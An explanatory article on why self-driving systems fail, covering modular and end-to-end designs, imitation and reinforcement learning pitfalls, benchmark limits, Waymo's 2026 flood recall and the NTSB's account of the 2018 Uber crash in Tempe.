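# Faults in self-driving vehicles, and why a learned controller may not recognise them as dangerous

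## How a self-driving system works and what counts as a fault

A self-driving vehicle uses sensors and a computer, instead of a human driver, to track what is on the road, choose a path, and steer, brake and accelerate along it. On 20 April 2026, an empty self-driving taxi owned by Waymo, an Alphabet company, reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

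The sensors picked up the water and the car responded by slowing down, and nothing in Waymo's account points to a broken part. FOX 32 Chicago's *Waymo recalls nearly 3,800 robotaxis for glitch* called the problem a "glitch", the usual press word. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) attributed it to a software defect and quoted a Waymo spokesperson who preferred "an area of improvement". These labels cover several different kinds of problem, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the system turns a sensor reading into braking.

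### From a sensor reading to the brakes

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van thirty metres ahead. The car's lidar, which times the echoes of laser pulses, returns a small cluster of points in three-dimensional space. The cameras return coloured pixels, and the radar returns a distance and a speed. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar supplies the geometry, cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar measures velocity and still works in heavy rain, fog or dust. Waymo's cars also carry a detailed map, which the software uses as one more input.

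To identify the pedestrian, the perception software combines these readings (sensor fusion) and marks out an object with a position, a size and a label, usually with a confidence score for the label. Tracking then matches the object from one instant to the next, which gives its speed and heading. Prediction estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds.

*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) examines a generic highway system whose planner receives a new list of objects every 50 milliseconds. Each entry gives the object's class, position, velocity and heading, plus a prediction for the next six seconds, with the uncertainty written as an interval around the velocity or a box around the position. Conrad and Schildbach assume that the list is complete and the predictions are reliable. On real roads,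 much of the trouble starts when objects are missing from the list or the predictions are wrong.

The planner they study uses model predictive control, a method that repeatedly solves a small optimisation problem. In general form, it looks for the commands *u* that

minimise Σₖ ℓ(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ, *o*ₖ), subject to *x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ) and *g*(*x*ₖ, *o*ₖ) ≤ 0.

Here *x*ₖ is the state of the car at step *k* (position, speed, heading), *o*ₖ is the predicted state of everything around it, and *f* is a model of how the car moves. The cost function ℓ adds up penalties for behaviour such as drifting from the lane centre, falling below the desired speed or braking hard. The constraints *g* are limits that no plan may break, such as a minimum distance from a pedestrian. The car carries out the first part of the lowest-penalty plan, then the planner solves the problem again with new data.

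The last stage, control, turns the planned path into steering, throttle and brake commands. It is mostly conventional engineering, in which a feedback rule compares the planned path with the actual one and corrects the difference. But perception and prediction are usually neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data. Planning used to be mainly hand-written, and developers are now switching to learned planners too.

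### Separate modules or one trained model

The chain just described is a modular design. Each module has its own task, and engineers can test it alone. The weak points are the connections between modules. *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) notes that modules often pass on only a few selected quantities, such as position, velocity and acceleration. Errors also build up from one stage to the next. If the pedestrian is looking at a phone, that information won't reach the planner unless somebody has created a field for it. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told the newsletter Understanding AI that "there's a lot of richness that is very hard to engineer", in *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

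The main alternative is an end-to-end model, a single trained model that turns sensor input into a planned path or driving commands. Tesla and the British company Wayve both describe their systems this way. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has said that the company's older modular software was much easier to debug, but that writing human values into code proved very difficult. With end-to-end models, it is often hard to find the source of an error or to justify a decision, according to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026).

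In practice the two designs overlap. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, count a system as end-to-end when its training aims at the final driving behaviour, even if the model still contains recognisable objects and maps inside. Waymo's current system fits that description fairly well. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), it has three large learned components:

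- a sensor fusion encoder for quick reactions;
- a vision-language model, which interprets unusual scenes with the help of general knowledge from Google's Gemini;
- a "world decoder", which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path.

During training, error signals run back through all the learned components of Waymo's system. The system also produces explicit objects and road features, and a separate validation layer on board checks each proposed path before the car follows it. Waymo argues that a pure end-to-end design risks failures nobody can explain, though it is defending its own product. Understanding AI suggests that the real differences between the companies are smaller than any of them admits. For anyone investigating a crash, the practical question is whether the system produces a list of objects that an engineer can check for the pedestrian.

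### Levels, limits and fallbacks

How much a fault matters depends on who is supposed to catch it. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed while a human supervises and remains the driver. The system Tesla sells to car owners as Full Self-Driving is this kind of driver assistance. A Level 3 system drives by itself but can call on a human to take over. A Level 4 system does the whole driving task within stated limits and needs no human to rescue it. NHTSA calls systems at Levels 3 to 5 automated driving systems (ADS). If a Level 2 car misses the pedestrian, a person is supposed to be ready to brake. At Level 4, the system itself is responsible for bringing the car to a safe state, as *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out.

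A system's stated limits are its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which it is approved to drive. Conrad and Schildbach's highway planner, for example, is limited to the German Autobahn, with no pedestrians or bicycles, temperatures from −20 to +50 °C, wind below about 74 km/h, speeds up to 130 km/h, and a road friction coefficient of at least 0.15. A city taxi's ODD is much longer, and some of its limits are harder to measure than temperature.

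When a Level 4 vehicle cannot continue safely, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state that is usually a stop, preferably out of traffic. It may also request remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere views the scene and gives advice or information, such as which lane is open, but does not steer the car. Both responses need a trigger. In Conrad and Schildbach's system, the trigger is a loss of guaranteed information at the planner's inputs, after which the function hands over to the driver (Levels 1 to 3) or takes the vehicle to a safe state (Levels 4 and 5). An object list that arrives on time and in the right format but omits a pedestrian would not activate that trigger.

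### Fault, error, failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of a problem, an error is the wrong internal state it produces, and a failure is the resulting wrong behaviour on the road. If a car-wash brush knocks a camera one degree out of line, the misaligned camera is the fault. At thirty metres, one degree shifts a pedestrian's estimated position by about half a metre, and that wrong position is the error. If the car then brakes late because the pedestrian seems to be still on the kerb, the late braking is the failure. A fault can be present for months without causing an error, and an error can be corrected before it does harm, for example when the system gives the lidar's estimate more weight than the camera's. Witnesses and dashcams record only failures, so investigators have to work backwards to find the error and the fault.

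The same late braking could have other causes, and calling them all "glitches" hides important differences. The misaligned camera is a malfunction, meaning that a part no longer does what its makers built it to do. A coding bug that confuses feet with metres is also a malfunction. Conventional safety engineering has long dealt with malfunctions, and a self-test can often find them.

Now suppose the camera is perfectly aligned and the code is correct, but the pedestrian is carrying a mattress. The training data included very few people carrying mattresses, so the detector does not recognise this one. Every part works as built, but the function is still not good enough for the situation. This is called a functional insufficiency, and the mattress is its triggering condition, the circumstance that exposes it. The insufficiency can be in performance, as here, or in the specification, if nobody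 defined what the car should do in some situation. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes how test engineers look for both kinds by starting from the ODD, listing conditions that might disrupt the system and building test scenarios around them. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains that ISO 21448, the standard for this kind of problem, does not class functional insufficiencies as "faults" in the sense used by the older standard for malfunctions, because they need different countermeasures. In the broader engineering sense, a fault is whatever causes the error, so the gap in the detector's training counts as one.

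Late braking can also occur when each part works as designed. Suppose the detector picks up a pedestrian early but with low confidence. The tracker, tuned to suppress false alarms, waits for several consistent detections before passing the object on. The planner is tuned for a comfortable ride and early notice, so it brakes gently at first. Each design choice is defensible, but together they leave too little distance to stop. Guan and colleagues describe a general pattern in which perception modules are optimised for detection scores that are only weakly related to good planning, and prediction modules produce forecasts that the planner cannot use well. Conrad and Schildbach also call interfaces a common source of safety problems. Under a strict reading of ISO 21448, many of these cases could count as insufficient specification of the whole vehicle, but they deserve their own name because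 testing each part separately will not find them.

### What the car can register as danger

The floodwater case does not seem to fit any of these labels at first, because the car detected the hazard and drove on. The planner's optimisation problem shows how that can happen. Danger can enter the calculation only through *o*, the description of the surroundings, or through ℓ and *g*, the penalties and limits. The planner cannot account for anything that perception does not represent. If perception represents standing water, and the planner applies a modest penalty on speed there but no prohibition, then the best available plan is to slow down and continue, and the software has computed it correctly. A human driver might feel uneasy without being able to say why, but the car's only equivalent is what its perception represents and its planning objective penalises.

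Learning changes where this limit lies but doesn't remove it. Waymo trains its driving model partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards or penalties for its actions in simulation, so the objective lies in the training process rather than in a formula that an engineer can read. The vision-language model lets the system represent more situations. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning beside a lane that is physically clear, and the model can supply a signal to turn around or take another route. That signal changes the vehicle's path only if the system gives it enough weight when choosing one.

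It can be hard to tell from outside whether a fault lies in a system's objective or its perception. After a Waymo car drove through a freeway construction zone, the company told NHTSA (2026) that the system had wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards (a fault in the objective) "and/or" had failed to recognise the zone (a fault in perception).

### Recalls of driving software

Much of the public evidence about such cases comes from recalls. In the United States, a recall is the legal procedure for correcting a safety-related defect, in software as well as hardware. Under *49 C.F.R. Part 573*, a manufacturer must report a defect to NHTSA within five working days of determining that it is safety-related, but may supply some details later. The report covers the number of vehicles or systems involved, the defect and its risk, the cause, a chronology and the remedy.

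No car needs to go back to a workshop. Waymo owns all 3,791 vehicles in the flood recall. On the day of the incident, four days before its Safety Board decided on a recall, Waymo restricted where and when they could drive, using weather controls and map changes to narrow the ODD. This was an interim measure, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy. In its acknowledgement letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA requires an amended report describing that remedy, then eight quarterly progress reports and three annual ones. In the construction-zone recall, NHTSA described the planned remedy as a free update that would let the software detect such zones and avoid entering them.

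The field for the cause is blank on the flood form. The public record therefore does not show whether the part at fault was learned or hand-written, or whether the car drove on because of a bug, an insufficiency or a mismatch between parts that each worked.

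## How training produces driving behaviour that nobody intended

If the faulty part in the flood recall was learned, nobody programmed the behaviour that went wrong, and investigators have to look for its cause in training. End-to-end models typically start with imitation learning, in which a neural network learns to reproduce what skilled drivers did.

### Copying a driver

Engineers record a person driving and divide the recording into moments. Each moment *i* supplies an observation *o*ᵢ (a camera image and the car's speed, for example), a navigation command *c*ᵢ such as "turn left at the next junction", and the action *a*ᵢ that the driver took with the wheel and pedals. Training then looks for the network settings θ that solve

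θ* = arg min Σᵢ ℓ(π(*o*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ; θ), *a*ᵢ).

*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) uses this form. The policy π is the function that turns an observation into an action, and the loss ℓ measures the distance between the policy's action and the driver's. An optimisation procedure adjusts the policy's settings θ in small steps until the total loss stops falling, and the resulting policy drives the car. Recent models usually copy the path the driver followed over the next few seconds, and a conventional controller operates the pedals.

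The loss measures how far the policy's path is from the driver's, regardless of the consequences. A path half a metre to the left of the driver's adds the same amount to the total on an empty road, where it is harmless, as it does beside a cyclist, where it may be fatal. Rare events also carry very little weight. If 100 hours of recordings include one near-crash lasting two seconds, it makes up one part in 180,000 of the data, so a policy could get it completely wrong and still have an excellent average.

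Recordings of good drivers contain few near-crashes and few recoveries from them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, point out that imitation gives the model one good action for each scene and almost no similar but unsafe actions to compare it with. Codevilla and colleagues found that performance can get worse as the dataset grows, because routine driving accumulates faster than varied driving. They also found that policies trained on the same recordings can perform quite differently, depending on the network's random starting values and the order of the examples.

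### How small errors grow

A policy's actions affect the images its cameras capture next. Suppose it steers slightly too far to the right on a bend and ends up 30 centimetres from the lane centre, a position the human driver almost never took. The view differs slightly from the training images, so the next action is more likely to be wrong, and the car drifts further. The imitation loss does not train the network to lower its confidence when this happens.

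The general term for this problem is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those on the road. External changes such as snow or a new type of vehicle can cause it, but in the bend the policy's own errors caused it.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let each time step cost between 0 and 1, with 1 for a step that the car spends outside its lane. On the states the human visited, the policy makes a mistake with average probability *e* per step. Over *T* steps, the chance of at least one mistake is then at most *eT*. After a mistake, the car may be in states that the training data never covered, so in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong, at a cost of at most *T*. Multiplying the two gives

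extra cost ≤ *eT* × *T* = *eT*².

Now suppose the policy has trained on the states it reaches itself, and its error rate there is also *e*. It makes *eT* mistakes on average. If each adds at most *u* to the total cost, the extra cost is at most *ueT*. With *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 100 (ten seconds at ten decisions a second), the first bound is 10, so in the worst case the policy that trained only on human states spends ten more steps out of its lane than the human would. With *u* = 1, the second bound is 0.1.

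Both figures are bounds, not predictions of what a particular car will do. Ross and colleagues note that quadratic growth does occur in some constructed problems, but a policy that reliably steers back to the lane centre will do far better. The linear bound also depends on *u*, the extra cost of one wrong action even if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. On a wide, empty road, the expert recovers within a few steps and *u* is small. Next to an unprotected drop, one wrong action can ruin all the remaining steps. *u* is then as large as *T*, and the linear bound is no better than the quadratic one.

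Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to obtain training data from the states the policy itself reaches. The policy drives, an expert labels each state it visited with the correct action, and the engineers add these examples to the dataset, retrain the policy and repeat the cycle. Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes it as a standard method. It is awkward to use on a public road because the policy has to get into danger before an expert can label the action that would get it out.

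In the *eT*² argument, an action is either right or wrong, which suits a choice between a few options. For such choices, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) showed that a different loss can remove the harmful dependence on *T*, according to the summary in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). But a steering angle is continuous, and a policy never matches it exactly. For continuous actions, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with *T*, even in systems that look well behaved. If the controlled system may be unstable, no method that learns only from fixed recordings can rule out such growth. These are worst-case proofs about specially built families of problems, which may not include ordinary lane-keeping.

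### Learning the wrong cause

A policy can also match the human's actions for the wrong reasons. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a camera that films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network can achieve a low loss by braking only when that light is on. On the road it fails to brake for pedestrians, because the light comes on only after braking has begun. If engineers cover the dashboard during training, the network learns to attend to the pedestrian instead.

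De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, though it is more commonly known as causal confusion. The network has learned to respond to something that correlates with the driver's action, rather than to its cause. Switching the light on by hand and watching whether the driver brakes would expose the mistake. Ordinary recordings do not show this, because nobody interfered with the light during filming.

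To test the idea, de Haan and colleagues gave policies extra information about the previous action. In the video game Pong, they showed that action as a symbol on the screen. The policies with this hint predicted the expert's moves better on recordings they had not seen, but scored fewer points when they played. The paper also reprints results from an earlier driving experiment in the game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy with access to the car's past path had a better prediction score than one without it (0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better), but it covered less distance (145 against 269) and had more collisions (6.49 against 3.38). The collision counts vary so much between runs that they are weak evidence on their own, but distance and human interventions were also worse with that access.

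Codevilla and colleagues found a related fault in simulated city driving, which they named the inertia problem. A car waiting at a red light is almost always still stationary a moment later, so zero speed is strongly correlated with no throttle in the recordings. A policy that learns this correlation may stay stopped when the light turns green. To address this, they trained the network to also estimate the car's speed from the image, so that it would rely more on visual cues and less on the speed reading.

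### Shortcuts in current models

The problem has persisted since 2019 despite much larger networks and datasets, usually under the broader name of shortcut learning. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) calls it an open challenge for end-to-end driving. The most common shortcut uses the car's own motion, or ego status. A car travelling straight at 50 km/h will usually be about 55 metres further along the road four seconds later, and a planner can predict that from the car's motion alone. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the shortcut to the usual architecture, which feeds ego status directly to the planning module and so lets it ignore the scene.

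"Blind" networks, which receive no sensor input, give an idea of how well this shortcut works on benchmarks. *DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) notes that simple networks of this kind have beaten leading methods on nuScenes, a widely used dataset, when the measure was distance from the human driver's path. On NAVSIM, a newer benchmark with safety checks, a network that receives only ego status scores 65.6 out of 100, compared with 88.1 for DiffusionDrive, a strong planner that uses cameras and lidar.

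The network may still be able to use the shortcut after the speed reading is removed. If it receives several video frames, it can infer the car's past motion from how buildings and road markings shift between them. *End-to-end Autonomous Vehicle Following System using Monocular Fisheye Camera* (2025) describes this problem in a system that follows a vehicle ahead, and uses a mask based on object type to counter it.

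*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It uses 100 pairs of short routes in the driving simulator CARLA. The two routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but the second has one change, such as the appearance of an obstacle. Across seven learned models, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes than on the unchanged ones. The success rate of a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's true state fell by only 1.8%, so the changed routes were passable. The table gives some of the largest drops, on a scale of 0 to 100 that combines driving score with success rate.

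| Situation | Model | Familiar version | Altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks without the main warning sign | TransFuser++ | 33 | 0 |
| Roadworks without the cones | PlanT 2.0 | 100 | 0 |
| Pedestrians walking along the lane | SimLingo | 98.5 | 19.7 |
| Wall across the road, usually with a printed road scene | All four of the strongest models | about 100 | 0 |

PlanT 2.0 had learned to steer round roadworks marked with cones, but without the cones it did not steer round an obstruction. Perception errors cannot explain this failure, because the model receives the exact position of every object from the simulator. In one test, TransFuser++, which has lidar, correctly detected a vehicle blocking the whole road and still planned to drive at full speed. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the models match familiar patterns and do not reason directly about which space is free.

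The models did better when they only had to slow down for something ahead, so some of what they had learned did carry over. Changing the appearance of pedestrians, leading vehicles and stop signs reduced the four strongest models' performance by 7.2% on average, compared with 53.6% for situations that called for unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

General knowledge from language training did not reliably solve the problem. SimLingo, which uses a vision-language model, lost 23.1% of its combined score overall, while TransFuser++ lost 16.5%. When pedestrians walked along SimLingo's lane, its text output often described a car or cyclist that was not there. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* questions more generally whether language improves causal reasoning in these models or just gives them another shortcut. All seven models in the *Fail2Drive* test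 are research systems driving in simulation, so commercial robotaxis on real streets may not show drops of the same size.

### Training with rewards

Reinforcement learning addresses two of the weaknesses of imitation. The policy drives in a simulator and receives a reward *r*ₜ at each step, and training adjusts it to increase the expected total reward, often written E[Σₜ γᵗ*r*ₜ], where γ is slightly below 1 and gives later rewards less weight. The policy therefore trains on states that it reaches by itself, including simulated crashes. The objective also accounts for consequences, since a collision reduces the reward however closely the path resembled a human's. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists one such system, RAD, among the remedies for causal confusion. RAD trains its policy in a 3D reconstruction of driving scenes and uses special rewards to guide it towards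 real causes.

Zhang and colleagues list the drawbacks of training in simulation, including the cost of building simulators, visual flaws in reconstructed scenes and differences between simulation and reality. It is also difficult to write a reward that accurately represents good driving. For example, a reward might subtract 1 point for each second of delay and 1,000 points for a collision. Waiting 20 seconds behind a cyclist would lose 20 points. Squeezing past with a 1% chance of a collision would lose 10 points on average, so training would favour squeezing past. The optimiser would be working correctly, and the fault would be in the penalties somebody chose.

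Raising the collision penalty to 10,000 makes the car wait, because squeezing past, with an estimated 1% risk of collision, now carries an average penalty of 100 points. But a merge with a 0.5% risk now carries an average penalty of 50 points, and the car may sit in a live traffic lane for most of a minute rather than attempt it. The reward may also penalise contact but not closeness, in which case passing a cyclist with five centimetres to spare scores the same as passing with a metre and a half. And if simulated cyclists always swerve out of the way, the 1% estimate is wrong, and the policy will learn to rely on cyclists swerving, which real ones may not do.

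CARLA's scoring rules contain a mild version of this mismatch. When Gerstenecker and colleagues covered stop signs with snow or stickers, SimLingo's recorded stop infractions rose from 6% to 33% of scenarios. The model still recognised the signs and stopped, but too far from the line to satisfy CARLA's rule. A reward based on that rule would penalise stopping early. A badly weighted objective may also have led to Waymo's construction-zone recall, although the public account does not show whether a training reward was involved.

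### Repairs aimed at failures

Recent repairs concentrate on the cases a planner gets badly wrong, and several report their results on NAVSIM. This benchmark gives a planner recorded sensor data from real streets, asks for a path covering the next four seconds, and scores the path with a formula of the form

score = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × …) × (weighted average of *q*₁, *q*₂, …).

The *p* terms are checks for collisions, leaving the drivable area and travelling in the wrong direction. The *q* terms cover qualities such as progress and comfort. If any *p* is zero, the whole score is zero, even if the *q* terms are high.

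Sural and Rajkumar define a zero score as a catastrophic failure. DiffusionDrive had 653 such failures in 12,146 test scenes, or 5.4%. Their system, DriveSafer, adds three penalties to DiffusionDrive's training loss: for planned points outside the drivable area, for coming too close to other road users, and for sudden changes in motion. When it plans, it also generates variants of the preferred path, with 5% changes in heading and speed and sideways shifts of less than a metre, then selects the one that looks safest given the map and the predicted positions of other road users.

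DriveSafer cut the failures by 48%, to 340. Most of the improvement came from keeping the car on the road, where failures fell from 448 to 154. The collision score rose only from 98.2 to 98.3, and the time-to-collision score fell from 94.7 to 94.6. The 48% reduction is therefore little evidence that the method helps a car avoid pedestrians or other cars. The method also needs an accurate map and a car that can locate itself to within a fraction of a lane. Sural and Rajkumar have not yet tried it on a real vehicle.

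*CorrectAD* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) changes the training data instead. The system starts from planned paths that would lead to a collision. Human experts describe the causes of a sample of these failures, and software clusters the descriptions into categories. A vision-language model then assigns each failure to a category, explains it in more detail and specifies the kind of scene to add to the training data. A video generator produces labelled scenes of that kind, and the system retrains the planner on the old and new data together.

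After this process, the planners no longer failed in 62.5% of the failure cases on nuScenes and 49.8% of those on a larger private dataset. Collision rates fell by 39% and 27% respectively. On nuScenes, the 39% is a drop from 0.31% to 0.19% for a planner called UniAD, while a second planner, VAD, improved only from 0.22% to 0.20%. When Ma and colleagues instead duplicated random training examples, UniAD's collision rate was 0.35%, so more data alone does not explain the gain. Because the system counts only collisions as failures, it would not correct a planner that ran a red light without hitting anything.

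Negative examples supply the comparison that ordinary imitation lacks. For each training scene, Zhang and colleagues search a library of about 16,000 paths for ones that lie close to the human's path but receive a zero score. They keep those at an average distance of 0.3 to 1 metre, and find at least one for 85.8% of their training samples. Training then adds a penalty

max(0, 0.9*a* − *d*),

where *a* is the distance from the unsafe path to the human's path and *d* is its distance to the model's path. If the unsafe path lies 0.8 metres from the human's, the penalty pushes the model's path away until the gap reaches 0.72 metres. On the human's own path the penalty is zero, so it doesn't conflict with imitation. A second training task teaches the model to rank the human's path above the unsafe ones in that particular scene.

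On navhard, NAVSIM's set of difficult scenes, the score rose from 37.7 to 40.4. Extra training without the negative examples raised it only to 38.2, so the negative examples account for most of the gain. In HUGSIM, a simulator in which the model's actions affect what happens next, the driving score rose from 64.0 to 81.7 on easy scenarios but fell from 16.1 to 14.2 on hard ones and from 12.6 to 10.8 on extreme ones. In the speed test, the model took 0.88 seconds to produce a plan, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 12 metres in that time.

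All three repairs leave a policy that can still fail. In *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026) therefore check the policy's commands against explicit rules before the car carries them out.

### What a benchmark score leaves out

A NAVSIM score measures how well a planner chooses a short path in a recorded scene. In the basic test, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the planner does, so a cyclist does not wobble when the car comes too close. The test also ends before small steering errors can build up much. The difficult set adds a second stage in which traffic reacts, but the follow-up scenes are generated in advance.

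The model that Zhang and colleagues trained scores 93.3 on the routine set, where the recorded human drivers score 97.9, but only 40.4 on the difficult set. NAVSIM's public protocol has no separate set for tuning, so they report their trials of different settings on the same difficult scenes. Those trials scored between 39.0 and 40.4, and the headline result is the highest of them. Part of the reported gain may therefore come from choosing settings that happened to suit these scenes.

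Models' rankings can also change when driving conditions change. PlanT 2.0 had the highest combined score of the seven learned models on the familiar *Fail2Drive* routes (86.4), but on the altered routes it scored 64.8, below TransFuser++ at 67.5. Gerstenecker and colleagues consider robustness in simulation necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads.

Even a perfect result on the routine NAVSIM set would not rule out rare failures. Its 12,146 scenes last four seconds each, which makes about 13.5 hours of driving. If a planner failed in none of them, and if the scenes were independent random samples of real driving (which they are not), the usual 95% upper bound on its failure rate would still be about one in 4,000 scenes, or one catastrophic failure every four and a half hours of driving.

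## Hazards the system misidentifies or does not anticipate

A planner that has learned to drive well may still steer into a pedestrian's path if the perception system has labelled her as a stationary object in the next lane.

### From a detection to a predicted path

To follow an object from one set of detections to the next, the tracker moves it forward to where it should be by now and looks for a detection nearby. Many trackers then use a Kalman filter, which in its simplest form corrects the expected position *x* with the measured position *z*:

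new *x* = *x* + *K*(*z* − *x*).

The weight *K* lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the sensor is precise and close to 0 when the measurement is noisy.

The system estimates a pedestrian's speed from her previously measured positions. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second. If each measured position is off by about 10 centimetres, two measurements taken a tenth of a second apart are almost useless for estimating her speed. Over a full second she moves 1.4 metres, so the same errors matter much less.

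Prediction combines an object's history with its class. Details of the system Uber was testing in 2018 are public because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined it after a fatal crash. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", then gave most objects a goal based on their class. For example, it normally gave a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. Objects in the "other" class had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary.

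An early error affects every later stage. If the system mislabels an object, it infers the wrong goal and predicts the wrong path for it, and the planner then finds a route that suits the predicted traffic rather than the actual traffic.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system was travelling at about 45 mph in Tempe, Arizona, with a human operator behind the wheel. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, away from any crossing. The NTSB's final report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software computed from the moment it first detected her, about 350 feet (107 metres) away.

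| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | No path; not in the SUV's way |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the left lane |
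| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane; the SUV plans to pass on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the SUV's path; emergency detected, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; an alert sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. It therefore lost the best evidence that the woman was crossing, which was her sideways movement. At an ordinary walking pace, she would have moved about six metres sideways between the first detection and the emergency. When a label lasted long enough for the software to build up some history, it used the goal attached to that label and predicted that she would travel along the left lane.

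At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer the SUV past the pedestrian on the right. That plan made sense for a stationary object, but she was walking towards that side, and 0.3 seconds later the route was no longer possible.

The operator had looked down for about five of the six seconds before the crash, while her phone streamed a television programme. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve before the crash site.

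### Which parts were learned

The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. Perception is usually learned, so the unstable labels are the part most likely to have come from training, but the NTSB mentions machine learning only in general terms. It also gives two different accounts of the misclassification. In one passage, it links the failure to the pedestrian being away from a crossing. In another, it says that the system could identify pedestrians but would not assign them the goal of crossing the road there, and it attributes the wrong labels to the general difficulty of identifying objects.

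Most of the other steps in the sequence were design choices. Uber's engineers had designed the software to discard an object's history whenever it gave the object a new label. They had included a class for pedestrians, but crossing in the middle of a block was not among the goals the software could assign to a pedestrian. The software could still predict such a crossing from a person's measured velocity, but only if it kept labelling the person a pedestrian from one moment to the next.

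Uber knew that people crossed roads in this way. Its operators told investigators that they had encountered such pedestrians during testing, and their training covered such encounters. The test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. In ISO 21448 terms, the missing goal was an insufficiency of specification, and more accurate sensors would not have fixed it.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking while its own system was driving. The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brake unit had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with these features switched on. The SUV avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph before impact in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

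After the crash, Uber updated the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and added crossing mid-block as a possible goal for pedestrians. In the company's own simulation, a later version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. That version included several changes, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

### Why a system waits before it brakes

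The one-second delay was also deliberate. Uber's software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³, to prevent a collision. It then held back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently.

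False alarms are a serious problem because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a fleet meets 100,000 ambiguous situations, such as a plastic bag blowing across the road, and 10 of them are real emergencies. If *p* is the share of real emergencies, *h* the chance of braking for a real one and *f* the chance of braking for a harmless one, then

share of hard stops that were needed = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

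Among 10 real emergencies and about 100,000 harmless situations, a system with a low threshold for braking might catch 99% of the emergencies and also brake in 1% of the harmless situations. It would then make 9.9 necessary stops on average and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one stop in 100 would be needed. With a higher threshold, it might catch 90% of the emergencies and brake in only 0.05% of the harmless situations. It would then make 9 necessary stops on average and about 50 false ones, so roughly one stop in seven would be needed.

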